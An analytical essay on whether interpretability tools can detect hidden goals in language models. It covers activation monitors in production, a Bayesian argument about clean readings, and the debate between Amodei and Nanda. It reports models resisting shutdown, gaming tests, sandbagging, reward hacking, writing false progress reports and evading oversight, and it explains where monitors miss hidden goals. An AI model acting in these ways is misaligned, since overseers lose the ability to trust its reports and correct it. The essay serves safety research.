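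OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the system wasn't running at the time. The incident is therefore a stronger argument for turning monitors on than for having them read activations instead of written reasoning. OpenAI may still be seeking more interpretability expertise. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work on neurons.

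Google DeepMind's published investigations of real models rely heavily on transcripts and changes to prompts. Nanda says his team looked through transcripts from Gemini 3's reinforcement learning and found a lot of strange behaviour. To investigate why models resisted being shut down, the team looked for a small change to the prompt that would stop the behaviour. This tests a cause directly, without interpreting activations.

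### Two laboratories change direction

This approach follows the strategy that DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up pursuing a complete explanation of how a neural network works. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure its progress on tasks with a clear result. The team still considers complete reverse-engineering worth attempting, but as one approach among several.

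One reason was disappointment with the existing tools. SAEs still left a substantial reconstruction error, which showed no sign of going away. Ablation results could be misleading, because later parts of a model can compensate for a part that researchers have removed. Most tools also worked poorly on large models acting as agents over long chains of thought, and this behaviour had become important.

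The other reason was that by late 2025, models recognised tests and exploited their graders, so researchers could study these behaviours directly instead of waiting for them to appear. The team's main example was the Sonnet 4.5 case, which had immediate practical value although the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues recommend that researchers use proxy tasks, measurable problems that stand in for a larger goal, to avoid fooling themselves. They suggest finding the hidden goal of a model organism or predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They also advise starting with the simplest method, such as prompting or a probe, and developing a new one only if that fails. CHIVE later provided a test much like the prediction task, and tools for reading activations didn't help with it.

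Proxy tasks can mislead too. In the essay's example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score perfectly on a benchmark of such cases and still miss strategic deception. A preference for measurable results may also discourage research whose use nobody can yet foresee. DeepMind's approach leaves some room for such work by letting researchers follow their curiosity for a limited period before they look for a task that tests what they found. That period is ideally two weeks, which is short for developing a new idea about how networks represent concepts.

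Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work that could help safety immediately or within six to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring misbehaviour that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

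Lindsey's reasons come mostly from events at the companies. Because of the incidents, Anthropic needed investigations it could explain to the public. Results from both Anthropic and OpenAI had also shown that written reasoning was becoming less informative. DeepMind's essay had argued mainly from the limits of older research, whereas Anthropic's update followed a year in which developers repeatedly had to explain what their models had done.

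### Monitors in production

Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text has proved tractable, and that Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A monitor needs to be far more accurate than a tool for exploring one transcript, because serious incidents are rare. Anthropic's search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of those transcripts would produce 481,000 false alarms. It would flag more than 19 million transcripts at a rate of 4%, which is how often the NLA reported evaluation awareness in ordinary use of Opus 4.6. A reviewer may also have to check a fluent but invented explanation for each alarm.

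When developers already know what to look for, they can use a probe, which takes less compute than a tool that writes descriptions. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reported a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and described probes that detect it in real time. Developers could run such a probe on every response and send suspicious cases to the slower descriptive tool.

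## Why finding no sign of a hidden goal does not rule one out

A developer who finds nothing suspicious in a model's activations can conclude that the model has no hidden goal only if the same tool would rarely miss one.

### How much a clean reading lowers the risk

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models, 100 of which have a hidden goal. The tool detects 90% of the hidden goals it can read and wrongly flags 5% of the models without a hidden goal. These figures are hypothetical because nobody knows the real ones.

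If the tool can read every goal, it flags 90 of the 100 models that have a hidden goal and misses 10. It also passes 855 of the 900 models that don't have one. Of the 865 models that pass, 10 have a hidden goal, so passing lowers the probability that a model has one from 10% to about 1.2%.

If the tool can read only 50 of the 100 hidden goals, it catches 45 of those and none of the others. Then 910 models pass and 55 of them have a hidden goal, so a model that passes still has about a 6% chance of having one.

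The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

P(goal | nothing found) = p(1 − r·d) / [p(1 − r·d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the risk before the test, r is the share of hidden goals that the tool can read, d is its detection rate on those, and f is its false alarm rate. The formula assumes that the tool never flags a model whose hidden goal it can't read. If it flagged those models at rate f, as it does models with no hidden goal, the 6.0% would be 5.8%.

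| Share of goals the tool can read | Risk after a clean reading | Risk after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 75% | 3.7% | 60% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 50% |
| 25% | 8.3% | 33% |

If a tool can detect only a quarter of hidden goals, detecting one is still informative, but finding none is very weak evidence that the model has no hidden goal.

Improving the tool's accuracy on the goals it can read does little to lower the risk that a model has a hidden goal despite a clean reading. If the tool can read half of all goals, raising its detection rate on those from 90% to 100% lowers the risk only from 6.0% to 5.5%. If the rate stays at 90%, adding an equally accurate tool that is limited to the same half lowers the risk only to 5.9%, even if the two tools' errors are otherwise independent. If both tools could read every goal, two clean readings would lower the risk to about 0.1%.

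So the conclusion depends almost entirely on r, which is unknown. Researchers can estimate a detection rate by testing a tool on models with known goals. To estimate r, they would also need a representative sample of the goals that the tool can't read.

### Goals the tool cannot read

A tool may be unable to represent a hidden goal. The ordinary lenses can show only single tokens, and a sparse autoencoder can show only the features in its dictionary, which is incomplete. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

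That is about 3%, but using 3% as the value of r would be a mistake. Dictionaries tend to capture common concepts first, and a goal may be a combination of common concepts. An auditor might then see every part of the goal in the feature list and still not recognise the goal.

A goal may also affect behaviour through a part of the computation that the tool doesn't read, just as Claude can keep track of line width without the Jacobian lens showing any number.

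Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, asked whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to make a finding of no hidden goal convincing, and how anyone would know that the part they had missed was harmless. One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Another replied that existing explanations account for 20% to 50%, at best, of the small parts of a model they cover.

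A further reply pointed out that the part researchers think they understand could also carry hidden information, for example in the exact strengths of features. If a feature labelled "Paris" has a strength of 3.0 on one prompt and 3.1 on another, later layers could treat the two values differently. Discarding whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct would not remove this information, and it would make the model less capable, as the experiments with reconstructed activations showed.

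### Representing deception without planning it

Suppose an auditor has a feature that is correctly labelled as responding to deception in general. The feature might be active when a model summarises a fraudulent email, suspects that a user is trying to trick it, or is about to write a false progress report. The model is planning to deceive someone only in the last case.

Crime novels can also trigger a reading of "deception", so a usable monitor needs a stricter rule, such as a higher threshold, to limit false alarms. A stricter rule also misses more hidden goals, which makes a clean reading less informative. Suppose the rule cuts false alarms from 5% to 1% but lowers detection from 90% to 60%. Even if the tool can read every hidden goal, the risk that the model has one after a clean reading rises from 1.2% to 4.3%.

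Comparing a model's activations with its task can help reveal a hidden goal. In a comment on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader gives the example of a model whose activations show complex bioengineering concepts while it writes a cake recipe. These concepts deserve investigation because the task doesn't explain them. The comparison is less useful when the task itself involves the dangerous subject. For example, a model that helps defend computer networks can be expected to represent intrusion and concealment as part of its work.

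A model can also deceive someone without representing what it is doing as deception. If training has rewarded a model for reporting success, it might represent a false report simply as the way to finish the task. Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. If a model's activations represent its behaviour in ways like these, an auditor who searches them for "harm" or "deception" could find nothing.

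Ablating a concept, which means removing it from the model's activations, often shows whether the concept reflects the model's own aim or only the text it is reading. If ablating "deception" turns a false progress report into an honest one, the concept was helping to cause the falsehood. If it only makes the model worse at summarizing a fraudulent email, the model was probably just using the concept to understand the email. But researchers can ablate only the concepts their tool has found, so this test can't make a finding of no hidden goal more trustworthy.

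### Goals that are inactive during the test

A hidden goal may be only a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way when the occasion arises. Someone who would lie to keep their job is probably not thinking about lying while buying bread. In a language model, the disposition is stored in the weights, which are the same for every prompt. The activations depend on the prompt, and they may contain no sign of the goal when the prompt is unrelated to it.

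In the sandbagging game, the model Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, so even a perfect reading of its activations on any other prompt might have revealed no sign of a hidden goal.

A hidden goal that is rarely active can be missed even in a large sample of transcripts. If it is active in one conversation out of 10,000, an auditor who reads 10,000 randomly chosen conversations has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These figures assume that the tool always detects the goal when it is active.

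Some planted objectives seem to show up even on unrelated prompts. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared on an arithmetic question, for example, though they may have been a trace of fine-tuning. In the model that cheated at coding, words about deception appeared only on coding prompts, as one would expect of a disposition.

Testers can try to create a situation that would trigger a hidden goal, for example by telling a model that its developer is about to replace it. If the model then misbehaves openly, the transcript is enough to show it. Reading the activations is more useful when the model recognises the test and behaves well for that reason, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done. Both methods can miss a hidden goal if testers don't think of the situation that triggers it.

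An auditor could instead look for the disposition in the weights, where it exists whether or not anything has triggered it. But existing methods for decoding weights, such as the one Petrowitsch and colleagues used to find words related to a backdoor, compare a fine-tuned model with its original version. An auditor can't make that comparison for a goal that emerged during the main training run.

### Planted goals and goals that emerge

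Researchers can measure a detection rate, such as the 90% above, only on models whose goals they already know, usually because they planted those goals. The rate is probably lower for goals that emerge in ordinary training. Fine-tuning can leave traces that make a planted goal easier to read, and in AuditBench, the white-box tools helped only with the type of model that was easiest to audit.

A comment on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggests that tests on model organisms may understate the advantage of white-box tools over black-box ones. AI companies put far more effort into making a product sound friendly than researchers put into a model organism's personality. Asking a model about its goals may therefore work unusually well on model organisms, while a commercial model's activations may be much more reliable than its answers. The commenter was only half convinced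 by this argument, because OpenAI had recently released a very sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

The argument is plausible, and it is a good reason not to dismiss white-box tools just because black-box methods beat them on planted secrets. But it only compares the two kinds of tool. A tool that reads activations could detect emergent goals better than interviewing the model does and still miss most of them.

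Researchers have some direct evidence that they can detect properties nobody planted in a model. For example, they detected Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, which came from its normal training, but they already suspected it was there. They have no comparable record of the emergent properties their tools missed, so they can't calculate a detection rate from successes like this.

### Amodei's case for a brain scan

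Amodei's argument for interpretability starts from the claim that a model's behaviour in front of testers is unreliable evidence of whether it is deceptive. He compares testing for deceit this way to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can reveal something but is obviously not dependable.

Amodei's long-term aim is a test like a brain scan that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. A developer would use it as a doctor uses an MRI, diagnosing a problem, treating it, and then scanning again to see whether the treatment is working. He thought such scans would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models.

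He was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. He also wrote that Anthropic aimed to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The 2027 date mattered because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He cited Anthropic's first auditing game as early evidence that the method could work, since some of the successful teams used interpretability tools.

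Even if Anthropic met the 2027 goal, a clean scan might not be very reassuring. If "most" means just over half of all hidden goals, then r·d is about 0.5, and a clean scan lowers a 10% risk to about 5.5%. If the scan could find 90% of hidden goals, a clean result would lower the risk to 1.2%.

The comparison with medicine is also imperfect. A doctor can find a tumour whatever the patient is doing, but a disposition to deceive may not appear in a model's activations until something triggers it. Training pressure could also make the model's internals less readable by the time of the second scan.

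### Nanda's case for layers

Nanda published his post on 4 May 2025, soon after Amodei's essay. Nanda had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards. He first framed the post as a reply to that claim, then changed the framing when he noticed that Amodei had not explicitly made it.

Nanda agrees that a deceptive model could fool behavioural tests, but he objects that people who make this argument often hold interpretability to a lower standard. Interpretability tools also miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to check them against. Models may also contain a long tail of messy rules and special cases. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the cleaner, more readable part of a model, but he isn't sure. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that one is safe, which fits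 the difference between the two risk columns in the table.

He does not expect any current approach to be highly reliable for superintelligent systems, by which he loosely means perhaps a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He hedges this forecast, partly because he can't predict what large numbers of advanced AI systems might discover if they worked on the problem.

Nanda therefore recommends several imperfect layers of defence. A probe that needs little compute could check every response and pass suspicious ones to a test that needs more, such as a language model that reads the chain of thought. Interpretability could also improve behavioural tests, for instance by changing whether a model represents its situation as an evaluation. On this view, a tool can be worth using even if it is less accurate than the others, as long as it makes different mistakes.

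Suppose we pair the hypothetical tool that can read half of all goals with a behavioural test. The test catches only 50% of hidden goals, but it works equally well on readable and unreadable ones. If it has the same 5% false alarm rate and its errors are independent of the tool's, clean results from both lower the risk to 3.3%. Adding the second activation-reading tool instead lowered the risk only to 5.9%, even though that tool was far more accurate on readable goals.

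However, some failures affect every check at once. If nothing in the tests triggers a goal, the model behaves normally, writes nothing suspicious and shows no sign of the goal in its activations. Assuming that the checks fail independently therefore understates the risk, which would be higher than 3.3% after two clean results.

### Replies and later statements

An early commenter on Nanda's post questioned his reliance on the chain of thought, because the systems most in need of control might well reason in a form that people can't read. Written reasoning became less informative in several leading models in 2026, which supports the concern. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Reading activations is therefore more valuable than it was when Nanda wrote, but finding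 no sign of a hidden goal in them is no more reliable as evidence that none exists.

The same commenter doubted that evidence from inside a model would convince other people that the model was deceptive. Another reader argued that traces of suspicious reasoning could help persuade them.

A more optimistic reply held that testers may not need to find every hidden goal. On this view, a model that is already fairly close to being aligned will tend towards either helping its developers make the next model more aligned or deceiving them while trying to pass its own goals on to its successors. Testers would then need to know only whether the general level of deception was high and rising or low and falling. Widespread deception might leave many signs, so r could be close to 100%.

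The commenter acknowledged that this depends on further assumptions. It also seems to leave out narrower problems. For example, a model that adds chocolate to recipes because it predicts that graders will like it fits neither description.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, were sceptical of the whole programme that Amodei wanted to expand. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a blog post from Stanford, defends the field by listing improvements it has led to, from a leading image classifier in 2013 to better ways of steering language models. These improvements are good evidence that interpretability is useful, which Nanda doesn't dispute, but a method can improve a classifier without being able to show that a model has no hidden goal.

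Nanda later repeated his main conclusion in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, excerpted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. He said he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and he didn't expect anything else to do so either. He still opposed large cuts to the research. He had also become enthusiastic about probes, and thought that developers who got the early stages right could be "pretty confident" that a system wasn't sabotaging them.

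Amodei's public emphasis has moved from speeding up interpretability to slowing AI development. In 2025, he described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and called on researchers and companies to invest more in interpretability. In September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

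In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei now treats looking inside the model as one safeguard among several, which is fairly close to Nanda's position. Anthropic's current tools are also well short of the goal Amodei described for 2027, and its own interpretability team doesn't yet treat them as a primary line of defence.
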